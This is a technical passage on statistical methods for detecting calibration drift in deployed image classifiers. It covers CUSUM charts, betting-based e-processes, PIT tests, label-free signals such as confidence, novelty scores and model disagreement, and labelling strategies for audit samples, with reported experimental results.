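A gambler who starts on the first day may lose nearly all their money before the new subtype arrives, a problem that a CUSUM avoids by resetting. With $q = 0.75$ and calibrated predictions of 0.9, the gambler typically has about $10^{-31}$ euros left after 1,000 images.

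The solution is to start a new gambler at every image, so that a late change doesn't have to overcome all the earlier evidence (*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, 2025). An analyst can add up all the gamblers' money or follow only the richest gambler. The second option is equivalent to a CUSUM.

If each new gambler brings a full euro, the total money grows even in a fair game, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The method still limits how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of 20, the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm, is at least 20 time points. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits this construction with the first proven limits on false alarm frequency for many problems in which the form of the distribution is unknown.

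To keep the lifetime guarantee, the gamblers must share a single euro. One way is to give the gambler who starts at image $\tau$ the fraction $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$ of it. These fractions add up to 1, so the gamblers' combined wealth is still an e-process. But a gambler who starts late has little money and needs much stronger evidence. The table shows approximate delays when predictions of 0.9 have a true rate of 0.75 after the change. The delays are calculated with $q = 0.75$ and count only the gambler who starts at the change, so the real delays would be somewhat shorter.

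| Images before the change | Required growth of that gambler's money | Images until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000-fold | 130 |
| 1,000 | 20 million-fold | 180 |
| 10,000 | 2 billion-fold | 230 |
| 100,000 | 200 billion-fold | 280 |

Each tenfold increase in the time before the change adds about 50 images to the detection delay. A CUSUM chart with one false alarm per 10,000 images needs 61 images on average to detect the change, regardless of when it happens.

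The mortgage monitor in Xu (2026), *Which Loans, Not How Many*, provides both guarantees. It tracks predictions of whether borrowers will repay early. One part is an e-process with a fixed start and a threshold of 20. It tests whether the calibration slope, which plays the role of $\gamma$ in the LLO function, has fallen below a set value, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Another part restarts every month and tests for any change in the slope, but Xu can guarantee only that its false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average.

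The proven limit on how often the restarted part raises false alarms was far above the actual rate in simulation. A monitor that raised a false alarm every 20 months on average would almost certainly raise one within 144 months. But when Xu simulated outcomes with a constant slope over 144 months of real loans, only 6 to 7% of the runs contained a false alarm.

### Tracking the loss

On an endless stream, a gambler who learns will also profit from errors too small to matter. If the true rate at a prediction of 0.9 has always been 0.88, a gambler who knew this would reach 20 euros after about 1,400 images. Recalibration is never exact, so a strict test of calibration will eventually reject almost any classifier, even if nothing has changed.

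Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by choosing a tolerance in advance. Their method monitors a loss, meaning any bounded measure of how bad a prediction was, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. It works as follows:

1. Measure the loss on held-out labelled images before deployment and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average.
2. After each deployed image, update a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound must remain valid however often one checks it.
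3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. One version of the lower bound requires only that the cases be independent, so the deployed data may drift in any way.

The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the test images. They set the tolerance at a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered alarms, although this is arguably the mildest of the tested distortions to a person. In a second experiment, they monitored how often sets of candidate labels contained the correct one. Only the most severe of three strengths of fog was consistently harmful.

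The Brier score is the natural loss for monitoring calibration, but it also rises when images become harder. Suppose the classifier gives every image a vehicle probability of 0.9, and 90% of them show vehicles. The average Brier score is 0.09. At dusk, the classifier gives every image 0.7, and 70% of them show vehicles. It is still perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score is now 0.21. The score would also have been 0.21 if the classifier had kept giving 0.9 while only 75% of the images showed vehicles. A monitor that tracks only the Brier score therefore cannot distinguish a calibrated classifier at dusk from an overconfident one.

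An analyst can correct for this by subtracting the Brier score that a calibrated prediction would have on average, $p(1-p)$. With $y = 1$ for a vehicle and 0 for an animal, the remainder is

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p).$$

The corrected loss averages zero at dusk and 0.12 for the overconfident classifier. It is still bounded, so the same method applies. However, it becomes negative for underconfident predictions, which could hide overconfidence elsewhere.

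A second weakness comes from averaging over the whole deployment. Suppose the loss rises by 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.05. After $n_0$ images before the change and $n_1$ images after it, the average has risen by

$$0.10 \times \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1},$$

which exceeds 0.05 only when $n_1$ is greater than $n_0$. If the new subtype arrives after 10,000 images, the average needs another 10,000 to cross the tolerance.

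In practice the delay is even longer, because both bounds have a margin of error. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound was about 0.025 above the measured loss. With that margin, the average has to rise by 0.075, which takes 30,000 images after the change. Their simulation of gradual drift hardly tests this weakness, because the drift begins after only 200 cases.

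Restarting the test limits the dilution. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the most thorough version, which starts a new test at every image and raises the alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 images. To guarantee 10,000 images, each test's chance has to be 1 in 10,000, which widens the bounds. The number of tests also grows with every image.

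A compromise that takes less computation is to restart the test every 1,000 images. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms come at least 20,000 images apart on average. When a change occurs, at most 1,000 earlier images dilute the evidence for it in the current test, and the next test contains none. But a small rise in loss may take more than 1,000 images to detect, in which case every test ends too early to detect it.

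Even without dilution, tracking the loss takes more labels than the calibration chart. When the true rate for images scored 0.9 falls to 0.75, the Brier score rises by 0.12. To confirm a rise of at least 0.075, an ordinary one-time confidence bound would need about 230 images, and a bound valid at all times would need more. The chart takes 61 images on average, but it assumes near-perfect initial calibration and does not allow for a specified amount of error. Tracking the loss therefore seems better for deciding whether a classifier is still good enough than for noticing a new subtype early.

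### Turning outcomes into uniform numbers

Another family of tests converts each prediction and its outcome into a number between 0 and 1, called the probability integral transform (PIT). For a forecast of a continuous quantity such as temperature, the PIT is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs are uniformly distributed, so, for example, a tenth of them fall below 0.1.

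A yes-or-no outcome needs some added randomness. Let $V$ be a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The PIT for an image with vehicle probability $p$ is

$$Z = \begin{cases} V(1-p) & \text{if the image shows an animal,} \\ (1-p) + Vp & \text{if it shows a vehicle.} \end{cases}$$

At $p = 0.9$, each animal image gives a random number between 0 and 0.1, and each vehicle image gives one between 0.1 and 1. If 10% of the images show animals, the numbers are spread evenly. If 25% do, the numbers are 2.5 times as dense below 0.1 as in an even spread, and 0.83 times as dense above it. These are the same factors as in the gambler's bet.

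For forecasts of most quantities, uniform PITs are a weaker condition than calibration, because errors in different forecasts can cancel. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that when there are only two possible outcomes, uniform PITs are equivalent to calibration at every predicted probability. An error at a predicted probability of 0.9 produces a step in the PIT density at 0.1, and an error at 0.6 produces one at 0.4. Steps in different places cannot cancel, so the density is flat only if there is no error at any probability.

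The equivalence fails with three outcomes. Suppose the reserve's classifier can also label an image "empty". For half of the images it gives animal, vehicle and empty the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and for the other half 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose also that the true frequencies are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 in the first half and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 in the second, following an example from Gneiting and Ranjan. The forecast for animals is then 0.25 too low in the first half and 0.25 too high in the second. These errors produce opposite steps at 0.5 in the PIT densities, which cancel, so the PITs are uniform overall. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe similar failures for continuous outcomes.

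Even with two outcomes, a test that discards $p$ is slower. Suppose half of the predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.1, while the true rates are 0.75 and 0.25. A gambler who sees the predictions and knows the true rates can increase the logarithm of their money by an average of 0.092 per image. A gambler who sees only the PITs can increase it by at most 0.049, and so needs nearly twice as many images to get the same evidence.

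Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, turned the check for uniform PITs into an anytime-valid test. Before each outcome, they choose a density curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and after the outcome they multiply the money by the curve's height at the new PIT. The average height of a density curve is 1, so the bet is fair if the PITs are uniform. They fit the curve to earlier PITs, using either beta distributions or a more flexible smoothing method. Overconfident predictions produce a U-shaped curve, and underconfident ones produce a hump in the middle.

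Continuous testing can also detect errors that later cancel out. In their weather example, forecasts are too high in the first half of the year and too low in the second. A single test at the end of the year might find nothing, but an e-process could raise an alarm in the spring.

Arnold and colleagues also cover forecasts issued before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. If a forecaster predicts the weather seven days ahead, one unexpected storm can spoil several forecasts before the first error is known. The method splits the forecasts into seven sequences, each taking every seventh day, and averages the results. To keep the 5% guarantee, the average of the seven sequences' highest values so far has to reach about 106 instead of 20. The wardens need this correction if the unlabelled images are likely to share the same mistake, as when one herd passes the cameras all week. A week's delay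 in labelling doesn't require it by itself.

### PITMonitor

A test for uniform PITs reacts to any miscalibration, including an error that was there from the start. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, proposes a monitor called PITMonitor that tests instead whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same. A true rate that has always been 0.88 at a prediction of 0.9 is therefore no reason for an alarm. For each new case, PITMonitor does the following:

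1. Calculate the PIT and find its rank among all PITs so far.
2. Convert the rank to a number between 0 and 1, adding a little randomness. If the new PIT is the 300th lowest of 1,000, the result lies between 0.299 and 0.300. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so these numbers are uniform whatever the distribution of the PITs.
3. Bet on the new number with a histogram of the earlier ones. With 100 bins, a bin that contains 1.5% of the earlier numbers pays 1.5 times the stake. Each bin starts with one imaginary observation, so no bin pays zero.
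4. Combine the bets from all possible start times.

The last step uses the shared euro described above. With $e_t$ the payoff at case $t$ and $w_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ the money of the gambler who starts there, the total is

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t).$$

An alarm at $M_t \ge 20$ keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

The guarantee assumes that, before any change, the PITs are independent draws from one distribution. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, a change in how often each probability occurs doesn't matter, because the PITs remain uniform. But if the classifier has always been overconfident when it gives a probability of 0.9, and it gives 0.9 less often at dusk, the distribution of the PITs changes and PITMonitor may raise an alarm. It also reacts when calibration improves.

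PITMonitor has difficulty detecting late changes for two further reasons. After a long quiet period, the histogram contains so many old values that new ones alter it slowly. PITs from after the change also join the pool used for ranking, so new values stand out less and less. Farran warns that the evidence may fade before it reaches the threshold, and suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) offers a different way to detect changes from an unknown starting distribution, with versions for both kinds of false alarm guarantee.

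Farran tested PITMonitor on artificial regression data, using a neural network that predicted a normal distribution for each case. Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. The table compares the results with those of ADWIN, a popular detector that shortens its window of recent data when the older and newer parts differ.

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm | 3.8% | 0.9% |
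| Mean delay, abrupt change everywhere | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Mean delay, gradual change everywhere | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Mean delay, local change that expands | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster in all three settings and raised fewer false alarms. PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms holds however long the stream runs, whereas ADWIN controls errors only within each window. A comparison over 2,500 cases without a change cannot show how much this matters after a million cases. Four other detectors, including Page–Hinkley, raised false alarms on about 90% or more of the streams, but Farran used their default settings without tuning them to the data.

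The local change most resembles a new subtype because it affects only part of the input space. It started small and expanded in steps, and PITMonitor's alarm came, on average, only after the last expansion. The delay for a real new subtype could be quite different, since the benchmark has no images or yes-or-no outcomes.

For a two-class classifier with labels, betting directly on the outcomes looks more promising than tracking the loss or using PITMonitor. The bet uses the predicted probability, so harder images do not count against the classifier. The lifetime guarantee still holds if the gamblers share one euro. The test can also include a tolerance by betting against the edge of the tolerated range, as Xu does when monitoring the overall level of the mortgage predictions. If the wardens accept a true rate as low as 0.87 at a prediction of 0.9, the gambler bets as though the prediction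 had been 0.87. When the true rate falls to 0.75 after 10,000 images, this tolerance raises the detection delay from about 230 images to 410.

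## What can be detected without any labels

Without labels, a monitor has only the deployed images, the classifier's outputs and whatever the analyst recorded before deployment, which are not enough to establish calibration. Suppose two reserves each photograph 1,000 distant winged silhouettes, and the classifier gives all of them a vehicle probability of 0.9. At the first reserve, near an airfield, 900 of the silhouettes are planes, so the classifier is calibrated there, but at the second, beside a lake, only 400 are. If the two sets of photographs look the same, the scores and every statistic calculated from them will be the same too. A monitor will therefore raise an alarm at both reserves or at neither, and will be wrong at one of them however many unlabelled photographs it has.

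The monitor has labelled images only of known subtypes, and these fit a rule that classes winged objects as vehicles just as well as one that classes them as animals. A person could tell a plane from a bird in a sharp photograph, but that would be labelling the image. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that finding a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Part of the reason is that anyone who could work out any classifier's accuracy without labels could reverse its answers for winged objects and check whether the accuracy rose, which would reveal the correct answers. Every label-free method therefore relies on some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

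### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest assumption is that the classifier is still calibrated. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that its mean confidence is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, even if harder cases become more common. They also derive a confidence interval for the estimate by treating each decision as having a probability of being correct equal to its confidence. In a simulation with calibrated scores, the estimate stayed correct on average as accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%.

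Estimating accuracy from mean confidence is circular when monitoring calibration, because the estimated gap between the two is always zero. For ResNet-50 on the new subtypes in ImageNet-25, mean confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 82.3%, but the true accuracy is 60.7%. With 500 such images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 86%, which excludes the true accuracy because the interval accounts for chance variation but not miscalibration.

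Mean confidence falls when new subtypes appear, but by less than accuracy does. If new subtypes made up a tenth of the ImageNet-25 images, accuracy would fall by 3.0 percentage points and mean confidence by 1.1.

Kivimäki and colleagues found the same dependence on calibration when they changed the mix of easy and hard cases in two artificial datasets. With recalibrated scores, the correlation between the calibration error and the error in estimated accuracy was 0.98 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other. In the second dataset, the true class boundary was curved, so logistic regression could not fit it. Recalibration on familiar data reduced the model's calibration error to 0.1%, but as hard cases became more common, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%. The accuracy estimate was then off by an average of 26.8 percentage points.

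Other estimators replace calibration with a different assumption. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The share of new images above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. In their tests, which included the subtype splits of BREEDS, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. However, in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation with calibrated scores, the method increasingly underestimated accuracy as the data changed. Another method starts with the held-out accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence on the new data. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, it estimates an accuracy of about 80%, hardly better than the estimate from mean confidence alone.

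In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence for each class separately and combine several kinds of confidence score. They report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. Their method is mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as different scanner settings. It would not solve the problem of new subtypes, because the correction for each class comes from known subtypes. For example, a correction that suited the known big cats in ImageNet-25 would be badly wrong for the new ones.

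Kivimäki and colleagues advise against relying on confidence alone when unfamiliar inputs may appear, and recommend monitoring the inputs as well.

### Novelty scores for single images

A novelty score should be high for images unlike those used in training. Su and colleagues tested three such scores on their networks. The simplest rises as the network's confidence falls. The energy score uses the network's outputs before the softmax, so it also reflects their overall size, which the softmax removes. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features are from the nearest class average, adjusting for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

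The table gives the chance that a random image of a new subtype gets a higher novelty score than a random image of a known subtype. A useless score would give 0.50. The results are for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on coarse classes.

| Dataset | Low confidence | Energy score | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Living-17 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
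| iNaturalist | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The new subtypes looked slightly less novel than the known ones by feature distance, which fits the earlier explanation that training on coarse labels merges the subtypes of a class. The two scores based on the network's outputs did better. Picking out errors doesn't fully explain this, because the values for these scores fell by at most 0.04 when Su and colleagues kept only correctly classified images.

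These scores are still too weak to identify which individual images show new subtypes. A low-confidence threshold set to flag 5% of known-subtype images flags 12 to 16% of new-subtype images on the first three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. If 100 of the reserve's next 1,000 photographs showed new subtypes, such a threshold might flag 14 of them and miss 86, while also flagging 45 of the 900 photographs of known subtypes.

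Pretraining makes feature distance much more useful. With the pretrained ResNet-50, its value on ImageNet-25 rose from 0.45 to 0.75. The wardens could check whether the same holds for their network by withholding a known subtype before deployment.

Even a perfect novelty score would not measure calibration. It would flag the new dogs in ImageNet-25, which ResNet-50 handled well, just as it would flag the new big cats. Novelty scores help find unfamiliar images, but someone still has to check whether the classifier handles them well.

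### Changes across many images

A score that is too weak to identify single images of new subtypes can still reveal a change in the stream. Suppose a threshold on the score flags 5% of known-subtype images and 14% of new-subtype ones. If new subtypes come to make up half of the stream, the flag rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. Among 500 images, the wardens would then see about 48 flags instead of 25. That increase is far larger than the typical chance variation of about 5 flags.

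If only one image in ten shows a new subtype, the flag rate rises to 5.9%. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would then need about 3,800 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The images don't need labels, so a busy camera network might supply them in a few days.

Counting flags discards information, so another approach is to compare the whole distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the old scores but only 45% of the recent ones lie below 0.3, the statistic is at least 0.15.

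In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this on four classifiers that score text sent to a language model as harmful or acceptable. The monitor kept the latest 100 or 200 scores and compared them with a fixed reference sample of the same size. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams that contained no change and took the 97th percentile of their highest KS statistics. The test streams switched abruptly from 500 acceptable texts to 300 texts of a different kind, most of them harmful.

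In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. Every other run failed because of a false alarm, either before the change or on the matching stream, rather than a missed change. On average, the alarm came 39.7 texts after the change with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 texts after it with a window of 200. Average delays ranged from 24 to 94 texts across combinations of classifier and change. On streams without a change, the false alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

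These are good results for detecting a change, but they do not measure loss of accuracy or calibration. Even a perfect classifier should give different scores when harmful texts replace acceptable ones, so an alarm in this experiment can occur without any loss of performance.

Ordinary variety in the inputs also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed several kinds of acceptable text, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The threshold has to be set using traffic as varied as what the classifier will receive. For the reserve, that means including data from nights, different seasons and bad weather.

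An abrupt and complete switch is also the easiest case to detect. In a separate simulation for one classifier, Leong mixed a constant share of changed texts into the stream. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of streams, and took about 365 texts. A CUSUM of the scores could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 texts. When the share was 12%, the CUSUM took 88 texts, while the KS monitor took 1,421 and detected the change in only 55% of streams. As with labelled outcomes, the CUSUM benefits from accumulating weak evidence. The simulated scores came from a simplified distribution, and Leong recommends checking the CUSUM on varied traffic before using it.

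Leong also tried a betting test on the scores. It needed no separate threshold for each classifier and raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams. But when changed texts gradually rose to 20% of the stream, it detected the change in only 13% and 30% of streams for the two largest classifiers, while the KS monitor detected it in 97% and 100%.

A change in scores or features can be harmless. The reserve's classifier may become less confident at dusk but remain calibrated, or it may handle a new subtype well. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example for models that use databases, in which losing an entire group of columns has little effect, while a short delay in updating another input does serious damage. The size of the change in the data is therefore a poor measure of how urgently the model needs repair.

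### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models is a more selective signal. If several models fit the known subtypes equally well but give different answers for a new image, the training data do not settle what that image shows. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a monitor called D3M, which works as follows:

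1. Train the network with a last layer that gives a range of plausible raw outputs for each image. The average over this range determines the normal prediction.
2. Take a batch of held-out images and draw many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges. Record the share of images on which the most discordant set differs from the normal predictions. Repeat this for many batches.
3. During use, calculate the same maximum disagreement for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded values.

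Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a change was known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of test images for the classes in CIFAR-10), and microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals. The table gives the percentage of changes detected with batches of 10 and 50 cases, with each method set to a 10% chance of a false alarm per batch.

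| Method | Heart disease (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing output distributions | 13 / 46 | 7 / 12 | 16 / 87 |
| Relative feature distance | 11 / 66 | 5 / 4 | 16 / 89 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 13 / 64 | 33 / 68 | 14 / 82 |
| Detectron | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the first two methods performed at about chance level, while all three methods that use several models detected most changes with 50 images. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal a loss of accuracy that tests on outputs and features miss. Detectron was the most reliable of the three, but it needs the original training data and retrains models on each new batch. D3M needs neither, but its results varied widely. On the heart disease records, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation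 of 33 percentage points across ten training runs.

The experiment that most resembled the appearance of a new subtype used hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 14 days on patients aged 18 to 52, then added older patients to the deployment data. Performance fell substantially, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. When they trained a model on records from before 2018 and tested it on later ones, performance hardly changed and D3M raised few alarms.

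D3M assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. If accuracy then falls, the true labelling rule is a model that fits the old data and disagrees with the classifier more often on the new data. A thorough enough search over a wide enough range of models would find that rule or something like it.

A rise in disagreement may not mean that accuracy has fallen, because models may disagree about planes even when the deployed classifier labels them correctly. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough rise does imply a loss of accuracy. The proof requires the rise to be at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is one such event, so the rise can never be larger than the distance itself. The condition therefore cannot be met when the data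 have changed, and the evidence that D3M's alarms indicate harm comes from the experiments.

D3M can also miss harmful changes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the alternative models can disagree as much on old data as on new data, its detection rate is at most about its false alarm rate, no matter how many cases arrive. A more accurate classifier makes this less likely.

New subtypes may be especially hard for D3M to detect because it varies only the last layer, which saves computation but limits the variety of its predictions. If the earlier layers give a bird nearly the same features as a truck, almost every version of the last layer will make the same mistake and call the bird a vehicle. An ensemble of separately trained networks also varies the features, but all its members still learn from the same known subtypes.

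The 10% chance of a false alarm applies to each batch separately, so the wardens would need a much stricter threshold for continuous monitoring.

### Learned error estimators

A second model can also learn to predict where the classifier makes mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's loss-tracking method to streams without labels.

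They train the estimator on labelled cases that the main model has not seen. Its predictions are crude, so they use it only to separate high-error cases from low-error ones. They use further labelled cases to choose a cutoff that finds as many high errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, the monitor counts the flagged cases and subtracts the rate of false flags measured before deployment. It then compares the result with the earlier rate of correctly flagged errors, using confidence bounds that allow continuous checking.

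Suppose the estimator flagged 10% of cases before deployment, 8% correctly and 2% falsely. If it now flags 18%, subtracting the original 2% of false flags leaves 16%, so the rate of high errors appears to have doubled from 8%. But the additional flags might all be unusual-looking planes that the classifier labels correctly. False flags would then have risen to 10% of cases, and the alarm would be false.

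The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their experiments. In the other half, the increase was often less than one percentage point, which a small extra tolerance could cover.

Even if the assumption holds, the monitor may miss a loss, because errors that the estimator fails to flag don't count towards an alarm. The estimator learns from mistakes on known subtypes, so it may not flag a misclassified plane that resembles images the classifier usually labels correctly.

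In their largest set of experiments, Amoukou and colleagues removed most or all of a subgroup from the main model's training data and gradually brought it back during use. They judged the monitor's alarms against those the same method raised when it had access to the true errors. On average, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The monitor had this advantage even though the error estimators explained only 10 to 26% of the variation in the errors.

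The results were weaker for changes that the experimenters had not designed. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income in each US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the change.

The monitor's performance depends heavily on the error estimator's training data, as one image experiment shows. A network that made many errors on photographs of blond men began to receive more of them, and the monitor did nearly as well as a version that used the true errors. But the estimator had been trained on a random labelled sample of the same collection, so its training data included blond men. It would have no labelled examples of a new subtype.

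### From signals to labels

Any of these signals can be a reason for the wardens to look at photographs sooner than planned. The flagged photographs are a good place to start because, in the earlier example, 14 of the 59 would show new subtypes, compared with about 6 of 59 chosen at random. Once someone has identified what the photographs show, the wardens can check whether the classifier's probabilities still match the outcomes.

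The absence of an alarm is much less informative than an alarm. If the network mistakes birds for trucks with high confidence, its scores, features and disagreement may hardly change, even though each of these errors greatly worsens calibration. The wardens therefore need to label some photographs even when no label-free signal raises an alarm.

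## Monitoring with labels for a sample of cases

The photographs that the wardens label form the audit sample, and Franck and colleagues' chart can run on this sample alone. The chart's statistic does not change when an unlabelled image arrives. When a label arrives, the chart adds that image's score to the statistic and calculates a new limit from the prediction for that image. Whether an alarm still indicates a loss of calibration depends on how the wardens choose which photographs to label.

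### Which samples keep the chart valid

The simplest valid way to choose which images to label is at random. If a computer randomly picks one image in 20, the picked images with a prediction of 0.8 show vehicles as often as all images with that prediction do, apart from chance variation. So if the predictions are calibrated on the full stream, they are also calibrated on the sample, and the false alarm rate per labelled image stays at the level the wardens set.

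The labelling rate can also depend on the predicted probability. Suppose the wardens label 20% of the images given 0.9 and 1% of those given 0.6. The sample then has a different mix of predictions from the stream, but vehicles still appear in 90% of the labelled images given 0.9. With $Y = 1$ for a vehicle and $R = 1$ for a labelled image,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid p,\, R=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid p)$$

whenever only $p$, past data and chance decide which images get a label. The chart compares each outcome with its own prediction, and its limits adjust to the mix.

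This freedom is useful because some labels carry much more evidence than others. If the predictions are too extreme by exactly the amount the scale-down chart is designed for, labeling a case with a predicted probability of 0.9 raises the statistic by 0.092 on average, while labeling one at 0.6 raises it by only 0.005.

Choosing which images to label by other features can make a calibrated stream look miscalibrated. Suppose half of the images given a probability of 0.8 are taken in the daytime, when 90% show vehicles, and half at night, when 70% do. The overall rate is 80%, so the stream is calibrated. If the wardens label only night photographs, the scale-down chart's mean score at 0.8 rises from −0.044 to +0.026, and the chart tends to climb towards a false alarm.

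Inverse-probability weights correct for this. Each labelled image counts as $1/\pi$ images, where $\pi$ is its probability of being picked. Suppose 1,000 night images and 1,000 daytime images have a prediction of 0.8, and the wardens label 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. They find vehicles in 70 of the 100 night images and 18 of the 20 daytime images, or 73% of the labelled images. With weights of 10 and 50, the count becomes 700 + 900 = 1,600 vehicles in 2,000 images, which is the correct 80%.

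The weights also add noise because one daytime animal counts five times as much as one night-time animal, so the chart needs more labels for the same reliability. Its simulated limits are no longer exact, because the simulation gives each labelled night image an 80% chance of showing a vehicle when the true chance is 70%.

The wardens can avoid weights by recalibrating day and night images separately before deployment. If 80% of the images scored 0.8 show vehicles in each group, labelling the groups at different rates doesn't bias the calibration check. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* extends this idea with a chart that tests whether the model is overconfident by more than a set tolerance for any kind of patient. If it isn't, the average overconfidence stays within the tolerance whichever patients are sampled, so the chart needs no weights. However,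 an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was wrong from the start.

### What a label budget buys

If the wardens label a random 5% of the images, the delay of 33 labelled images in the CIFAR-10 study becomes about 660 images in total. The next table converts, in the same way, the delays calculated earlier for a prediction of 0.9 and a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 labelled images.

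| Share of new images | Labels until the alarm | Images until the alarm at 5% labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 600 |
| 20% | 120 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 460 | 9,200 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 32,000 |

The wardens can shorten this delay by changing the control limit. One false alarm per 10,000 labels is one per 200,000 images, which may be stricter than they need. If they accept one per 10,000 images, they can set the chart to one per 500 labels. When new images make up 30% of the stream, the average delay then falls from 61 labels to about 30, or from about 1,200 images to about 600.

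No choice of limit helps much with a very rare subtype. If planes are 1% of the stream and the wardens label 5% of it, they label one plane per 2,000 images on average. They have a 37% chance of labeling none in a given 2,000 images, and need about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of labeling at least one. At a prediction of 0.9, a share of 1% is also far below the scale-down chart's break-even share, which is 7% even if none of the new objects are vehicles. But a warden who sees a single plane knows at once that it is something new, so the subtype is worth recording along with the coarse class, although the chart doesn't use it.

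### Labelling only suspicious images

Labeling only images about which the classifier is uncertain would be a poor way for the wardens to find new subtypes, even with so few labels. On the new subtypes in ImageNet-25, half of ResNet-50's decisions had a confidence above 0.93, and an audit limited to less confident decisions would never include those images. Such an audit would not cause false alarms, since confidence depends only on the predicted probability, but it would give the chart no evidence about confident errors.

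In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty differently. Their method matches each new batch of cases to the previous one so that the total distance between matched cases is as small as possible. Following these matches back to the original labelled data gives each new case a mixture of old labels, and the case is uncertain if those labels conflict. When average uncertainty passes a threshold, the method requests labels for the most uncertain cases.

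This method works for gradual change. One test of it uses yearbook portraits from several decades, in which each year's pictures resemble those of the year before. But if the earlier images show only trucks and deer, none of them closely resembles a bird. If the method matches the bird only to trucks, the old labels all agree, and the bird appears certain to be a vehicle.

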